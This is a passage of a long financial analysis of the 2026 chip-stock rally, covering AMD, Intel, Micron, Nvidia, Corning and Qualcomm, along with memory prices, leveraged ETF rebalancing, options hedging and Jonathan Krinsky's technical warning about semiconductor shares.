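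Indexes of smaller companies contain none of the largest chip makers, so they help show how much the rest of the market rose. On 6 May the S&P Mid Cap 400 rose 1.8% and the Russell 2000, an index of small US companies, rose 1.4%. Both are close to the S&P 500's 1.46%, so the market as a whole probably rose by about that much for reasons unrelated to chips. The SOX would be a worse benchmark because it rose partly as a result of AMD's news, which had lifted its members. Intel's abnormal return measured against the SOX would be about zero, since their returns were almost identical.

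## The argument that AI spending was moving beyond Nvidia

AMD, Intel and Nvidia together supplied less than half of the SOX's gain on 6 May. Jordan Klein, an analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho, attributed such broad gains to a possible "changing of the guard in AI". Samantha Subin of CNBC called that week the starkest illustration of this change so far, in an article reproduced in Pension Pulse's *Let The Chips Fall Where They May?* (2026). She wrote that investors were now buying companies that had hardly figured in the early years of the AI boom.

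| | Main business | Week to 8 May | 2026 to 8 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Memory | more than +37% | more than doubled |
| AMD | CPUs and GPUs | about +25% | more than doubled |
| Intel | CPUs | about +25% | well over +200% |
| Corning | Optical fiber | about +18% | more than doubled |
| Nvidia | GPUs | +8% | +15% |

The SOX was up 66% for the year by then, more than four times as much as Nvidia.

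Klein's phrase suggests that new leaders were replacing Nvidia. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners gave a milder account, in which Nvidia can keep growing. He said AI demand first benefited Nvidia and Broadcom and then spread to makers of memory, networking parts and chipmaking equipment, as reported by Benzinga (2026).

### Whether investors were leaving Nvidia

Nvidia rose 8% that week, and on 6 May alone it beat the S&P 500 by more than four percentage points. In a rotation, investors move money from one group of shares to another. If they had been moving it from Nvidia to Micron and Intel, Nvidia should have fallen or at least lagged behind the market. Before that week it had been up only about 6% for the year, so more than half of its 2026 gain to date came in the week that Subin chose as her example.

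In dollars, Nvidia gained the most of the five. It was worth about $5 trillion, so its 8% rise added nearly $400 billion. Micron's rise added a little over $200 billion and AMD's about $150 billion.

Even so, some investors may have rotated from Nvidia into memory shares, and Nvidia might have risen 12% without that selling. Prices alone aren't enough to tell, because every share one investor buys is sold by another.

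Data on holdings would help to tell rotation from broader buying. Large US fund managers have to report the shares they held at the end of each quarter. If the same funds held fewer Nvidia shares on 30 June than on 31 March, and more shares of Micron or Intel, they had rotated. If they kept their Nvidia shares and bought the others with new money, or by selling shares outside the chip industry, their buying had broadened. The number of shares is a better measure than the value of a holding, which changes with the price. These reports would give only a rough answer, because they come out weeks late and leave out bets against a share.

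Daily returns offer a quicker way to tell rotation from broader buying. If investors were rotating out of Nvidia and into Micron and Intel, Nvidia should tend to lag the market on days when the other two beat it, whereas with broader buying all three should tend to beat the market together. Trading on 6 May fits broader buying, but it was only one day.

Investors can sell Nvidia's shares while its customers buy more of its chips, or the reverse. Company results, which now run to November 2026, are therefore better evidence than share prices of whether data center builders were spending less with Nvidia.

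### Why AI agents need CPUs

GPUs do almost all the computing for a chatbot's answer, and the CPU does little more than pass the question in and the text out. An AI agent also needs CPUs to carry out its commands. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The model, running on GPUs, writes a command to search the code. A CPU runs the search and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next command. Later the agent changes the code, and a CPU runs the program's tests to check the fix. If the agent takes 40 steps and each one keeps a CPU core busy for 15 seconds, the task uses ten minutes of CPU time.

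Intel's April results gave investors the first strong sign that this mattered for sales. The results also lifted AMD's shares and led several analysts to upgrade the company. Gil Luria of the brokerage D.A. Davidson called the CPU an "indispensable foundation of the AI era" and raised his price target for AMD from $220 to $375, according to Quartz (2026).

AMD's second-quarter results supported the argument. AMD (2026) reported revenue of $11.536 billion, just above the top of the range it had forecast on 5 May. Data center revenue reached $6.7 billion, up 107% from a year before and 16% from the first quarter of 2026. The annual increase looks larger because US export controls had hurt AMD's sales of AI chips in the 2025 quarter.

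In the third quarter, data center revenue grew a further 28% to $8.546 billion, according to Infobae. The business's operating margin, which had slipped to 28% in the first quarter, recovered to 34%, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AMD (Q3 Results)*.

These totals combine CPUs with AMD's Instinct GPUs, so they don't show by themselves how much agents contributed. The doubling of server CPU sales is better evidence. But AMD expects its AI accelerators to grow faster than its server CPUs in 2027. Much of AMD's future growth therefore depends on competing directly with Nvidia in GPUs, which has little to do with the argument for CPUs.

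Intel's later results suggest that AMD was not growing mainly at Intel's expense, a question that share prices had left open in May. Intel (2026) reported that revenue in its data center and AI business rose 78% in the third quarter to $7.3 billion, which its finance chief, David Zinsner, called the company's strongest data center growth in 15 years. Since the two largest makers of server CPUs were both growing very fast, the market must have grown a great deal, even if AMD also took some share.

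Some of the extra spending on CPUs will go to Nvidia, which sells them too. It reported strong demand for its Vera processor sold separately from its GPUs, and expected total CPU revenue to more than double in its 2028 fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

### The memory shortage

Memory makers cannot quickly produce more when demand rises. They first need a cleanroom, a nearly dust-free factory hall, and then have to install machines and increase production gradually. High-bandwidth memory worsens the shortage of ordinary memory because manufacturers use the same DRAM capacity to make both.

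With supply nearly fixed, buyers bid up the price. Klein told clients that prices surge in a shortage while the makers' expenses "rise only modestly". Micron's accounts fit this closely. In the quarter to 28 May 2026, its revenue was $32.2 billion higher than a year before, while its cost of goods sold was only $0.6 billion higher (Micron, 2026).

| Quarter ended | Micron's revenue ($ billion) | Adjusted gross margin |
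|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2025 | 9.3 | 39.0% |
| 26 February 2026 | 23.9 | 74.9% |
| 28 May 2026 | 41.5 | 84.9% |
| 3 September 2026 | 54.2 | 87.0% |

*MU Stock Drops After Hours* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports the September margin and attributes it to higher selling prices. Micron forecast revenue of about $61.5 billion for the following quarter. Investors who bought memory shares in early May because they expected profits to jump were right.

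The usual objection to memory shares is that chip prices move in cycles. High prices lead manufacturers to build factories, the factories open at about the same time, and prices collapse. Micron's costs in the September quarter were about $7 billion. If it sold the same chips at the same cost, but prices fell until its gross margin was back at 39%, quarterly revenue would drop from $54.2 billion to about $11.6 billion and gross profit would fall by 90%.

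New supply is coming, but slowly. Micron's capital expenditure was $27.4 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, and it planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. Most of the increase over its earlier plans was for construction, mainly to add cleanroom space faster in late 2028 and afterwards. The shortage could therefore last for some time, but valuing Micron on its current profits doesn't account for what might happen after 2028.

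#### Double orders and long contracts

The strategist Peter Boockvar's worry about double and triple orders applies especially to memory chips. In March Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told CNBC that key customers were getting only half to two-thirds of what they required. But a customer that needs 100 units and expects to receive half of its order has reason to order 200. If Micron then delivered 100, the customer would have all it needed, but Micron would count half of the requirement as unmet. Mehrotra's figure may therefore overstate the shortage.

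Micron's contracts make such orders much riskier for the buyer. By June it had signed 16 five-year "take-or-pay" agreements, which oblige the customer to pay for the agreed amount whether or not it still wants the chips. The customers included four of the largest cloud companies, and the agreements fixed volumes and set firm pricing terms, according to Fortune (2026). ABC Money's *Micron record revenue tops $133bn, but shares barely budge* (2026) reported that by the end of September Micron had 26 agreements, which it expected to cover more than 35% of its revenue through 2030.

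A company that has to pay for every chip is unlikely to order twice what it needs. But it and all of its competitors can still overestimate their needs, and the contracts would then shift the loss from Micron to its customers. Up to 65% of Micron's revenue would also come from outside the agreements and be fully exposed to a fall in prices.

Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and production capacity rose from $119 billion at the end of April to $390 billion in late October, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia attributed most of the latest increase to multiyear memory contracts. If demand for its systems weakened, it would still owe much of this money.

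#### The cost to other chipmakers

High memory prices also reduced sales of devices that use other companies' chips. Global smartphone shipments fell 20% in the September quarter to a 14-year low, according to CNA's *Qualcomm shares slide as smartphone weakness clouds growth push*. AMD's gaming revenue fell 40%, although its PC chip sales rose 7%.

Intel suffered more because PCs still bring in more of its revenue than data centers do. Its PC revenue fell 5% to $8.1 billion in the third quarter. It forecast total fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, below the roughly $17 billion analysts had expected, and its shares fell about 30% after the announcement. Intel expected the PC market to shrink by 12% in 2026 and a further 10% in 2027, according to *Intel-Aktie verliert ein Drittel an Wert* (2026). Intel also couldn't make enough server processors to meet demand, partly because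 some materials were scarce and a factory in Israel had closed temporarily.

In May, investors bought shares in both Intel and Micron because they expected both companies to benefit from AI spending. By October, the high prices Micron charged for its chips were one of the main causes of Intel's trouble. AI demand can spread to many kinds of chipmaker and still lower profits at some of them.

### Corning's deal with Nvidia

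The largest AI models need many GPUs that constantly exchange partial results. Copper wires carry these signals well over short distances, but the signals weaken along the way, and faster ones weaken sooner. Light in a glass fiber travels much farther with little loss, so builders have more reason to replace copper with fiber as AI systems grow from a few servers to whole racks and rows of racks.

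Under the deal of 6 May, Corning will build three US factories devoted to optical technology for Nvidia. Nvidia also got the right to invest up to $3.2 billion in Corning. Subin thought the deal was probably a major step in Nvidia's move from copper cables to fiber. Corning already had a $6 billion agreement to supply the fiber for Meta's data centers through 2030.

Corning rose 12% on the day of the Nvidia deal, which was about two-thirds of its gain that week. In this case, the money supposedly moving beyond Nvidia came from Nvidia itself, as a customer and perhaps later as a shareholder. If Nvidia's sales fell, Corning would probably lose business too, so its gain supports Goldberg's account better than Klein's phrase.

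### Intel's reported agreement with Apple

Reports of dealings with Apple also contributed to Intel's gain that week. Bloomberg's report of Apple's talks with Intel and Samsung lifted Intel's shares 13% on Tuesday 5 May. They rose another 14% on Friday, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had reached an agreement with Apple to make some of the processors for Apple's devices. Intel and Apple declined to comment.

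Most of Intel's gain came on days with news about Apple. Its shares rose 13% and 14% on those two days, which compounds to 29%, more than the roughly 25% they gained in the whole week. They therefore fell by about 3% over the other three days, including the one after AMD's results. Some of Tuesday's gain was part of a general rise in chip shares, since the SOX gained 4.2% that day.

That news had little to do with AI spending. Apple would put the processors in its own devices, and Intel would earn money as a foundry, a factory that makes chips other companies design. Much of Intel's 25% gain is not evidence of a change in AI leadership, although the table of weekly gains lists it as such.

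In October, Intel's foundry business still had no outside customers of significant size for its newest manufacturing processes, according to DonanımHaber's *Intel hisseleri çakıldı, zayıf PC pazarı beklentileri vurdu* (2026). Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he expected to announce several within two quarters.

Intel's accounts are consistent with this. The foundry's revenue rose 58% in the third quarter to $6.7 billion, but Intel deducted $6.3 billion for sales between its own divisions. If the foundry made nearly all of those sales, other companies paid it only about $400 million. A large contract with Apple would take years to show up in revenue, so these figures don't prove the May report wrong.

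### Qualcomm and the hope of data center sales

Qualcomm is the clearest case of a stock that rose ahead of any AI revenue. Its shares gained in May on an unconfirmed report of a deal with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, while its revenue was falling. Tae Kim, who wrote a book about Nvidia, called Qualcomm the "problem child of the current chip rally". In Invezz's *Intel, Qualcomm fall* (2026), he pointed out that Qualcomm was losing business at Apple, that the market for Android phones was weak, and that Nvidia was about to challenge it in Windows PCs. He wrote that its data center chips were a "hope and dream" and that its engineers were leaving for competitors.

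The results up to November support Kim's view of the phone business. Qualcomm's revenue fell 8% from a year earlier to $10.32 billion in the September quarter, and its adjusted profit fell 28%, according to dpa-AFX's *Qualcomm Swings To Q4 Profit* (2026). Sales of phone chips fell 26%, or about $1.8 billion.

Kim was too dismissive of Qualcomm's data center business. In September the company signed an agreement that lets Amazon buy up to $60 billion of its AI chips and related products. Microsoft and Meta are also customers. CNA reported that Qualcomm forecast $650 million of data center sales for the December quarter, about a fifth more than analysts expected. That would replace a little over a third of the phone revenue it had lost. Qualcomm is targeting $15 billion a year in data center sales by fiscal 2029.

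In return, Qualcomm gave Amazon the right to acquire up to 25 million Qualcomm shares as it meets its purchase commitments. Qualcomm valued these rights at about $1.8 billion, equivalent to a 3% discount if Amazon buys the full $60 billion. The discount would be larger if Amazon bought less but still received most of the shares. AMD has made similar arrangements with some of its largest customers, and Hargreaves Lansdown warned that much of AMD's growth relies on a small group of buyers. Investors who see such orders as proof of demand should allow for the shares buyers receive.

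### Where the extra spending went

By the autumn, sales figures could show which companies had received the additional money. The table compares each company's revenue in its latest quarter with the same quarter of 2025. The figures for Nvidia, AMD and Intel cover only their data center businesses, while those for Micron and Qualcomm cover all revenue.

| | Quarter ended | Revenue ($ billion) | Change in a year | Change ($ billion) |
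|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | October | 107.6 | +110% | +56.4 |
| Micron | September | 54.2 | +379% | +42.9 |
| AMD | September | 8.5 | +97% | +4.2 |
| Intel | September | 7.3 | +78% | +3.2 |
| Qualcomm | September | 10.3 | −8% | −1.0 |

Nvidia's data center business grew faster than AMD's or Intel's, from a far larger base. Its share of the three companies' combined data center revenue rose from 86% in the autumn of 2025 to 87% a year later. Customers were buying many more CPUs, but their spending with Nvidia increased even more. These figures exclude Broadcom and the chips that cloud companies design for themselves, and Nvidia could have lost ground to them.

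Adding the memory maker Micron's revenue to the total changes the result, with Nvidia's share falling from 72% to 61% over the year. This exaggerates the shift somewhat, because part of Micron's revenue comes from phones, PCs and cars. The total also counts some money twice, since Nvidia buys memory and includes its cost in the price of its systems. But the change is so large that memory makers must have received a much bigger share of AI spending than before. The sales figures support the memory shortage more strongly than any other reason investors had in May for looking beyond Nvidia.

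Nvidia's largest customers show some sign of spreading their purchases across more suppliers. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest cloud data centers, grew 71%, while sales to smaller cloud companies and other businesses nearly tripled. Hyperscalers' share of its data center revenue therefore fell from about 69% to 56%. AMD's and Intel's data center businesses both grew more than 71%. If they sold mainly to the same hyperscalers, those buyers were spending a slightly smaller share of their chip budgets on Nvidia, and Nvidia was making up for it with new customers.

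AMD may gain on Nvidia in the following quarters. It expected its data center revenue to rise by about 50% in the fourth quarter as it shipped more Helios racks, compared with Nvidia's latest quarterly increase of 21%. That would take AMD's quarterly data center revenue to about $12.8 billion, roughly an eighth of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to October. AMD forecast total revenue growth of more than 80% for 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026).

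## Leveraged funds, options and the weight of chips in the market

Rising sales gave investors a reason to buy chip shares in the spring of 2026. Some funds and options dealers also bought because they have to buy shares after a rise and sell them after a fall, whatever they think of the companies. Their trading can enlarge a move that began with company news.

### How a leveraged fund rebalances

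A leveraged fund is an exchange-traded fund that aims to return a multiple of the daily move of an index or a share. SOXL, a US fund, aims for three times the daily move of the NYSE Semiconductor Index, according to its manager, Direxion (2026). SOXX tracks the same index, which has 30 members, like the SOX.

Suppose a threefold fund has $10 billion of investors' money. It starts the day with $30 billion of exposure, so it gains or loses as much as if it owned $30 billion of the shares. If the index rises 4.5%, roughly what the SOX gained on 6 May, the exposure grows to $31.35 billion and the investors' money to $11.35 billion. To deliver three times the next day's move, the fund needs exposure of 3 × 11.35, or $34.05 billion, so it must buy another $2.7 billion, usually near the close.

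The general formula is:

required trade = *L*(*L* − 1) × *r* × *A*

Here *L* is the fund's multiple, *r* is the index's return that day and *A* is the fund's assets at the start of the day. For a threefold fund, *L*(*L* − 1) is 6. The trade has the same sign as the return, so the fund buys after the index rises and sells after it falls. An ordinary index fund has a multiple of 1, so its required trade is zero.

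Inverse funds, which bet against an index, also buy after it rises. The rise loses them money while increasing the size of their bet, so they have to buy back part of it. Their orders therefore add to those of leveraged funds that bet on a rise. For an inverse fund with a multiple of −3, the factor is 12, twice that of a threefold fund of the same size.

SOXL gets much of its exposure through swaps, contracts in which banks pay it the index's return. The banks hedge by trading the shares, so the market receives the same orders as if SOXL had traded them itself. Yinhong Zhao of Princeton proves this for a simplified case in *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026).

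The table applies the formula to SOXL on three days. The returns come from the fund's daily values in YCharts' *Direxion Daily Semiconductor Bull 3X ETF (SOXL)* (2026). For the first two days, assets are calculated by multiplying those values by 134.75 million, the number of shares that Stock Analysis' *Direxion Daily Semiconductor Bull 3X ETF (SOXL)* (2026) listed in late April. The June asset figure comes from TipRanks' *SOXL Holdings Information* (2026).

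| | SOXL's assets before the move ($ billion) | Index's move | Required trade ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | 16.6 | −3.7% | sell 3.7 |
| 6 May | 19.5 | +5.0% | buy 5.8 |
| 5 June | 30.6 | −10.4% | sell 19.0 |

The 6 May figure would be too high if investors had withdrawn money since late April. AMD made up 6.48% of the index at the end of March. At that weight, about $375 million of the $5.8 billion would have gone into AMD. The company's market value rose by roughly $110 billion that day.

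Rebalancing also changes what investors earn over longer periods. If a share gains 10% two days in a row, it is up 21%, and a twofold fund is up 44% before costs, as Murray and Sammon (2026) show in *Measuring Longer-Horizon Leveraged ETF Performance*. If the share gains 10% and then loses 10%, it is down 1% and the fund is down 4%. The fund gains from a steady trend because it keeps adding to a winning position, and it loses when prices swing back and forth.

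Both effects appeared in the summer. From 22 June to late July, SOXX fell about 25% and SOXL nearly 63%, according to Hindustan Times' *Why leverage turned the AI chip sell-off into a market rout*. A threefold fund would have lost about 58% if the 25% fall had been perfectly steady. Most of the other 5 percentage points came from swings along the way.

### Investors who traded the other way

The formula assumes that no money enters or leaves the fund. In April, investors withdrew $9.6 billion from SOXL even though it returned 164.3%, according to Morningstar. When investors withdraw $1, a triple-leveraged fund has to cut its exposure by $3, so these withdrawals required about $29 billion of sales.

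SOXL's rebalancing purchases that month were probably about as large. Each day, a threefold fund must trade an amount equal to twice its own return times its assets, and SOXL's daily returns in April add up to about 100%. If its assets averaged $14 billion, it had to buy roughly $28 billion. SOXL may therefore have added almost nothing to the demand for chip shares over the month, although it could still have enlarged the moves on single days.

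SOXL's investors bought when prices fell. After the July fall, SOXL and two unleveraged chip funds had the largest weekly inflows of all exchange-traded funds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Semiconductor ETFs SMH, SOXX, SOXL Top Weekly Fund Flows For First Time* (2026). *SOXL, TQQQ Attract Record Inflows Amid Leveraged Bets* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reported that investors put a record sum of more than $9 billion into SOXL over two weeks in October, while its price was falling.

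These inflows weaken the claim by Tyler Neville, a former derivatives trader, that leveraged funds turned the July fall into a rout. He made it in 鉅亨網's *槓桿ETF踩踏效應？*, which put the assets of all leveraged funds at a record of about $218 billion before the fall. Neville was right that the funds had to sell, but new money flowing into SOXL also required purchases, so an estimate of net selling that leaves them out is too high.

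### Measured effects on prices

A large order moves a price less if other traders expect it. Anyone can estimate a leveraged fund's order during the day from its published assets and the index's return so far. Some traders buy early and sell to the fund at the close, which can keep the closing price from jumping.

Research on US funds is divided. Zhao's review cites Ivanov and Lenkey (2018) and Brøgger (2021) among the studies that found modest effects, and Tuzun (2013) and Todorov (2024) among those that found larger late-day moves. Zhao argues that both sets of findings can be right, because the effect depends on the size of the funds' orders relative to the trading available to absorb them.

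Zhao measures this feedback by its "loop gain". If the loop gain is 0.1, a 1% rise makes the funds buy enough to lift the price by another 0.1%, which makes them buy a little more. The total rise is 1/(1 − 0.1), or 1.11%, and the funds account for a tenth of it. The loop gain was between 0.03 and 0.10 for all but one of the US stocks Zhao studied. If AMD was within that range on 6 May, leveraged funds contributed about 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points of its 18.6% gain.

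If funds push a price too high, it should soon fall back. Zhao tested this with data from January 2024 to July 2026 and found no statistically significant next-day reversal for AMD or Nvidia. The index that SOXL tracks fell 2.8% on 7 May, losing more than half of the previous day's gain, but a single reversal could easily be chance, and the index rose 5.6% the next day.

### Korea's single-stock funds

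The clearest evidence of a large effect comes from South Korea. On 27 May the Seoul exchange listed 16 leveraged funds, each tied to either Samsung or SK Hynix, the country's other big memory maker. The Week's *The tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the funds held $3 billion at launch and later about $9.1 billion, and that individual investors bought 92% of them. The funds started three weeks after AMD's results, so they cannot explain Samsung's rise on 6 May. SK Hynix, however, already had a sizable leveraged fund in Hong Kong.

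Zhao estimates that the trades leveraged funds worldwide had to make in SK Hynix averaged 22.4% of all trading in the stock after the launch and reached 50.4% on the peak day. The figure is 10 to 100 times smaller for the largest US index funds.

Other traders could profit from orders of this size. If US chip shares rise overnight, traders in Seoul know that the funds will have to buy SK Hynix at the close, so they buy at the open. Their buying raises the day's return, which enlarges the funds' order, and the traders then sell to the funds at the close. The price ends the day too high and falls back the next day, which forces the funds to sell.

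Zhao found this pattern in Samsung and SK Hynix after the launch. On average, about 75% of their first-day response to overnight US news had reversed by the next day's close. The two stocks had shown no comparable reversal before the launch, and other Korean shares did not show one either.

The funds seem to have enlarged the swings much more than the overall fall. SK Hynix's annualized volatility over nine weeks was 136.7%, and Zhao's model estimates that it would have been 100.0% without the funds' effect on prices. The stock's July drawdown was 50.1%, compared with an estimated 43.5% to 49.2% without that effect. The paper is preliminary and these estimates depend on its model, but the reversals are visible in the prices.

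In late July, Korea's financial regulator asked fund managers to spread their trades over the day. Zhao's simulations suggest that this would make the swings larger. Traders already know most of the funds' order when the market opens, and they can buy ahead of it at any hour.

### How options dealers add to a rise

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a set price until a set date. The seller is often a dealer, a firm that earns money by quoting prices and does not want to bet on the share. The dealer buys some of the shares to protect itself.

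Michael Lebowitz, a portfolio manager, explains how dealers hedge the calls they sell in Advisor Perspectives' *Gamma And Momentum* (2026). An option's delta is the amount its price changes when the share moves by $1. If delta is 0.50, a dealer who has sold calls on 100 shares buys 50 shares. Delta rises with the share price, and at 0.60 the dealer needs 10 more shares.

Gamma is the change in delta for each $1 move in the share price. Suppose dealers have sold 100,000 contracts on 100 shares each, with a gamma of 0.05. A $1 rise then makes them buy 500,000 shares (0.05 × 100 × 100,000). If this buying pushes the price up further, they have to buy again, which traders call a gamma squeeze.

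When the price falls, delta falls too, and the same dealers sell shares. Dealers may instead have bought more options than they have sold, for instance when shareholders sell them calls to earn income. They then sell shares as prices rise and buy as prices fall, which dampens both moves.

#### Option trading in May

Retail investors bought calls at an unusual rate in May. *Upside Chasing in Tech Stocks Surges to Covid Extremes* (2026), by Mandy Xu of the exchange operator Cboe, covers ten big technology stocks, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Call purchases made up more than 52% of the new option positions that retail investors opened in these stocks on Cboe's exchanges. That share was over 15 percentage points higher than a month earlier and the highest since the meme-stock boom of 2021, when retail investors drove up shares that were popular on social media. Call sales fell to 17% of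 new positions, from 24% earlier in the year. Both changes left dealers with more sold calls to hedge.

Option trading across the US market averaged 70.8 million contracts a day in May, 30.4% more than a year before, according to SIFMA's *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2026). Share trading grew by only 10.3%. Some of the most extreme activity was in small companies such as Penguin Solutions, which builds AI computing systems. Its call volume on 13 May was about 66 times its average, according to E*TRADE's *When the chips are up* (2026).

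Small companies are more exposed to a gamma squeeze because fewer of their shares are available to buy. Lebowitz's example is the car rental company Avis, whose share price went from about $150 in late March to nearly $850 and back within weeks. Avis had few freely traded shares, and investors had bet heavily against it. AMD was worth nearly $690 billion on 6 May, so dealers would have needed to buy far more stock to have a comparable effect.

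By 11 May the effect had reversed for the S&P 500 as a whole, though individual shares can differ from the index. Lebowitz wrote that dealers' hedging had supported the index's rise from its March low, but that within six weeks their position had become one of the most dampening on record. The direction can also change within a day. An (2026), of the options-data firm SpotGamma, described how hedging of same-day S&P 500 options had reinforced a rise in May.

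Mint's *Are U.S. Markets Acting Like Meme Stocks?* warned of a pullback after the monthly options expiry on Friday 15 May, because dealers would no longer need to hedge the expired options. The index behind SOXL fell 3.9% that day and 2.5% on Monday. But inflation had just exceeded expectations and bond yields were rising, and either could also have pushed chip shares down.

### How much of the rally came from these flows

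Nobody has measured how much of the spring rally came from leveraged funds and option hedging. Zhao's US estimates suggest leveraged funds played a small part. No comparable estimate exists for options, partly because outsiders have to infer dealers' positions from trading data.

The timing doesn't settle the question either. People buy calls because shares are rising, and Xu's figures date from 11 May, after most of the gain. Intel's gain at the close on 6 May was no larger than its gain in after-hours trading the evening before, so the funds' closing orders added nothing visible to it. But traders who expected those orders could have bought in advance.

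Higher profit forecasts for 2026 don't explain the whole rally. In January, analysts expected chip companies in the S&P 500 to earn 62% more in 2026 than in 2025, and by mid-May they expected 95% more, according to CNA. That raised expected earnings for the year by about a fifth, while the SOX had risen by more than 60%. The difference can't be used to measure the effect of leveraged funds and options, because investors may also have raised their profit forecasts for later years.

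Hedge funds were taking profits on chip shares by 22 May, according to Goldman Sachs' *How Hedge Funds Are Trading Semiconductor Stocks* (2026), but the bank saw no sign that the funds had turned against AI companies.

### What this meant for index funds

On 11 May the 19 chip and chip-equipment companies in the S&P 500 made up 18% of its value. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at JonesTrading, calculated that chip and memory shares accounted for 70%, or about $3.6 trillion, of the $5.1 trillion the index had added in 2026, CNA reported.

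An ordinary S&P 500 fund holds each company in proportion to its market value. Someone with $10,000 in such a fund therefore held about $1,800 of chip stocks, perhaps without deciding to invest in them. That proportion had grown because chip stocks had risen faster than others, without the fund needing to buy more of them.

If chip shares fell by the 25% to 30% that Krinsky considered possible and all other shares held steady, the fund would lose 4.5% to 5.4%, or $450 to $540. The loss would be larger if the fall came from doubts about AI spending that also hurt cloud and equipment companies, and smaller if investors moved their money into other shares in the index.

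The S&P 500's calm in May hid some of this risk. Xu found that the VIX, which measures how much movement option prices imply for the index, had fallen by 4 points in a month, while a similar measure for individual shares had risen by 1. Four of the index's eleven sectors had fallen even as the index gained over 9%. When shares move in different directions, their effects on the index partly cancel out. If they started falling together, the index would become much more volatile.

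A fund that gives each company in the S&P 500 the same weight would have had about 3.8% of its money in those 19 companies, so a fall of 25% to 30% in their shares would have cost it about 1%. But it would also have missed most of what chip shares had added to the ordinary index that year.

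## What Jonathan Krinsky warned and how he measured it

Krinsky estimated in a note on 6 May that chip shares could fall by 25% to 30%. He is chief market technician at BTIG, which sells research to large investors. According to BTIG's *Jonathan Krinsky, CMT*, he previously held the same post at three other firms, including Miller Tabak, where he had started in equity and derivatives sales and trading.

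Krinsky is a market technician and holds the field's professional qualification, Chartered Market Technician (CMT Association, *Fill The Gap Episode Thirty-Three, with Jonathan Krinsky, CMT*, 2023). Technicians study past prices and trading volumes for patterns that came before earlier rises or falls, on the theory that investors tend to repeat their behavior. Most stock analysts instead use a company's accounts to forecast its profits, estimate what the shares are worth and compare that with the price. Besides studying prices and volumes, Krinsky uses gauges of investor sentiment and intermarket analysis, which compares price movements in different markets, such as shares and bonds, according to BTIG.

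A technical analyst can therefore expect a share price to fall without disputing the company's results. Suppose a share trades at 25 times expected earnings. If analysts raise their earnings forecasts by 20% but investors will pay only 15.6 times expected earnings, the price falls by about 25%.

Krinsky had already found parallels with the dot-com era in July 2025. He pointed out then that the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, had closed above its 20-day moving average for 60 sessions in a row, according to Dow Jones' *Party Like It's 1999* (2025). More than nine months later, the Nasdaq Composite was at a record despite a correction in March.

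### The note of 6 May

Krinsky thought semiconductor stocks might have peaked on 6 May. He wrote that the day had "all the makings of a swing high in semis", according to Dow Jones' *Top-Performing Nasdaq Stocks Are Partying Like They Did near the Peak* (2026), a syndicated MarketWatch article. A swing high is a peak on a chart with lower prices before and after it, so nobody can confirm one on the day. He reasoned that shares often peak on good news, and investors that day had both strong earnings and hopes of peace in the Middle East.

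Krinsky expected a much smaller fall than the one after the dot-com peak, when the SOX lost 84% from 2000 to 2002. He thought company fundamentals, such as sales and profits, did not support share prices then, and he called fundamentals "clearly better today." An 84% fall turns $100 into $16, and the investor then needs a 525% gain to recover, compared with 43% after a 30% fall.

Krinsky also admitted that he had "clearly been too cautious" about chip shares recently. But he still called their rise "actually more extreme" in some ways than the dot-com bubble, according to a CNBC article by Samantha Subin that Pension Pulse reproduced.

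Krinsky also asked whether other shares could make up for a fall in chip shares. A few days later, chip companies made up 18% of the S&P 500. If they fell 25% to 30%, the rest of the index would have to rise 5.5% to 6.6% for the index to stay flat.

Krinsky's remark about good news is true of many peaks but doesn't help much in predicting one. Good news is common around peaks, because prices peak when investors are most optimistic, but it is also common on other days in a rising market. If a year has 60 days of good news for chip shares and three major peaks, all on such days, each of those days has a 5% chance of being a peak. In this case, the chip fund SOXX reached a new high within two days, on Friday 8 May, according to Real Investment Advice's *Parabolic Semiconductor Rally Is Pricing In 2028 Already* (2026).

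Other technical analysts were less sure what the chart meant. On 5 May, Meisler (2026) accepted in *Semiconductors Go Parabolic* that chip shares might be in a "blow-off", a last steep rise before a reversal. She answered "Yes and no" to the question in her headline of whether the rise was parabolic, meaning that it kept getting steeper.

### The 784% average

Krinsky compared the rally with 1999 by looking at the ten Nasdaq-100 shares that had risen most over the past year. They had gained 784% on average. That was more than the top ten gained in 1999 and more than the 622% average for the year before the March 2000 peak, according to Richmond (2026) in *SanDisk Up 558% This Year as Chip Stocks Outpace the 1999 Dot-Com*.

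Beating both of those figures is not much stronger evidence than beating one, because the year before the Nasdaq's peak on 10 March 2000 and the calendar year 1999 overlap by nearly ten months.

SanDisk topped the 2026 list. The rest, according to Dow Jones, were six other makers of chips or chipmaking equipment (Micron, Intel, Lam Research, AMD, Marvell and Applied Materials), the disk-drive makers Western Digital and Seagate, and the media company Warner Bros. Discovery. Krinsky measured the biggest winners in the Nasdaq-100 but made his forecast for the SOX, whose largest member, Nvidia, was not among the ten. Nvidia had risen about 140% from its April 2025 low.

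#### The effect of one share

More than half of the 784% came from SanDisk. Pension Pulse put its gain at 4,162% over the year to about 8 May. Ten gains that average 784% add up to 7,840 percentage points, and SanDisk supplied 4,162 of them, or 53%. The other nine shares gained, on average:

(7,840 − 4,162) / 9 = 409%

The 409% is approximate because SanDisk's figure is from two days later. It is well below the 622% average of March 2000, but that average includes that year's best performer. If that stock gained *x*%, the other nine gained an average of (6,220 − *x*)/9 percent, which equals 409% when *x* is about 2,540. So if it gained less than about 2,540%, the other nine did better than their 2026 counterparts, and leaving out both leaders would reverse Krinsky's ranking.

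The median, the value halfway down a ranked list, is a better measure when one share has risen so much, because SanDisk could have gained 800% or 8,000% without changing the median of the ten.

#### Choosing the winners afterwards

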